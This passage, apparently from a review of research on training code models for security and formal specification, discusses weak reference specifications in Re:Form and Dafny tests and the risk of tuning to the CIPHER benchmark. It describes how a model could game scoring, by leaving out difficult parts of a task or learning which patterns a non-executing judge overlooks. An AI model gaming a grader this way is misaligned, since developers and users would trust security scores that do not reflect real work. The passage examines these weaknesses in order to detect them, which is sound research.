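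One published example of a weak specification, for a program that handles weather data, is debatable. The generated precondition requires humidity and pressure to be at least zero. The reference requires every value, including humidity, to be at least −273.15, which is absolute zero in degrees Celsius. The generated version failed because it excludes inputs that the reference allows, even though negative humidity makes no physical sense. A reward based on a reference can penalise a reasonable specification when the reference is odd.

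An omission in the reference specification is more serious for security. If the reference does not require a fresh nonce for each message, a generated specification can omit this rule and still earn the full reward. Re:Form also asks the model to describe existing code, so an accurate specification may record a design flaw as intended behaviour.

The trained model sometimes described what a program should do instead of what the code did. In a test of six small programs, it wrote that an absolute-value function must return a non-negative number, and Dafny rejected the faulty code. Dafny also rejected a function meant to return the larger of two numbers, for a similar reason. But in another of the six, the mistake was in the model's specification.

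### Tuning to a benchmark

A benchmark can become a training target if developers use its score as a reward or keep the model version that scores best. Manolov and colleagues worry that developers could tune models to the patterns in CIPHER without making them more secure. They call this "Goodhart-style optimization", after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.

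CIPHER's judge does not run the programs, so a model could raise its score by leaving out the difficult parts of a task or learning which patterns the judge overlooks. Manolov and colleagues plan to publish the full list of weaknesses and the scoring system so that others can extend the benchmark and detect models tuned to it. Publication would also make this tuning easier, so the extensions would need tasks that developers had not seen.

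Several of the training studies guarded against the simpler problem of a model having already seen the test questions. Liu and colleagues checked their training prompts for overlap with the test sets, and SecureVibe removed tasks that appeared in both its training and test sets. Such checks cannot detect whether a model has learned what a particular analyser does and doesn't flag. Detecting that requires a second kind of test, such as the one in which SafeCoder did badly.
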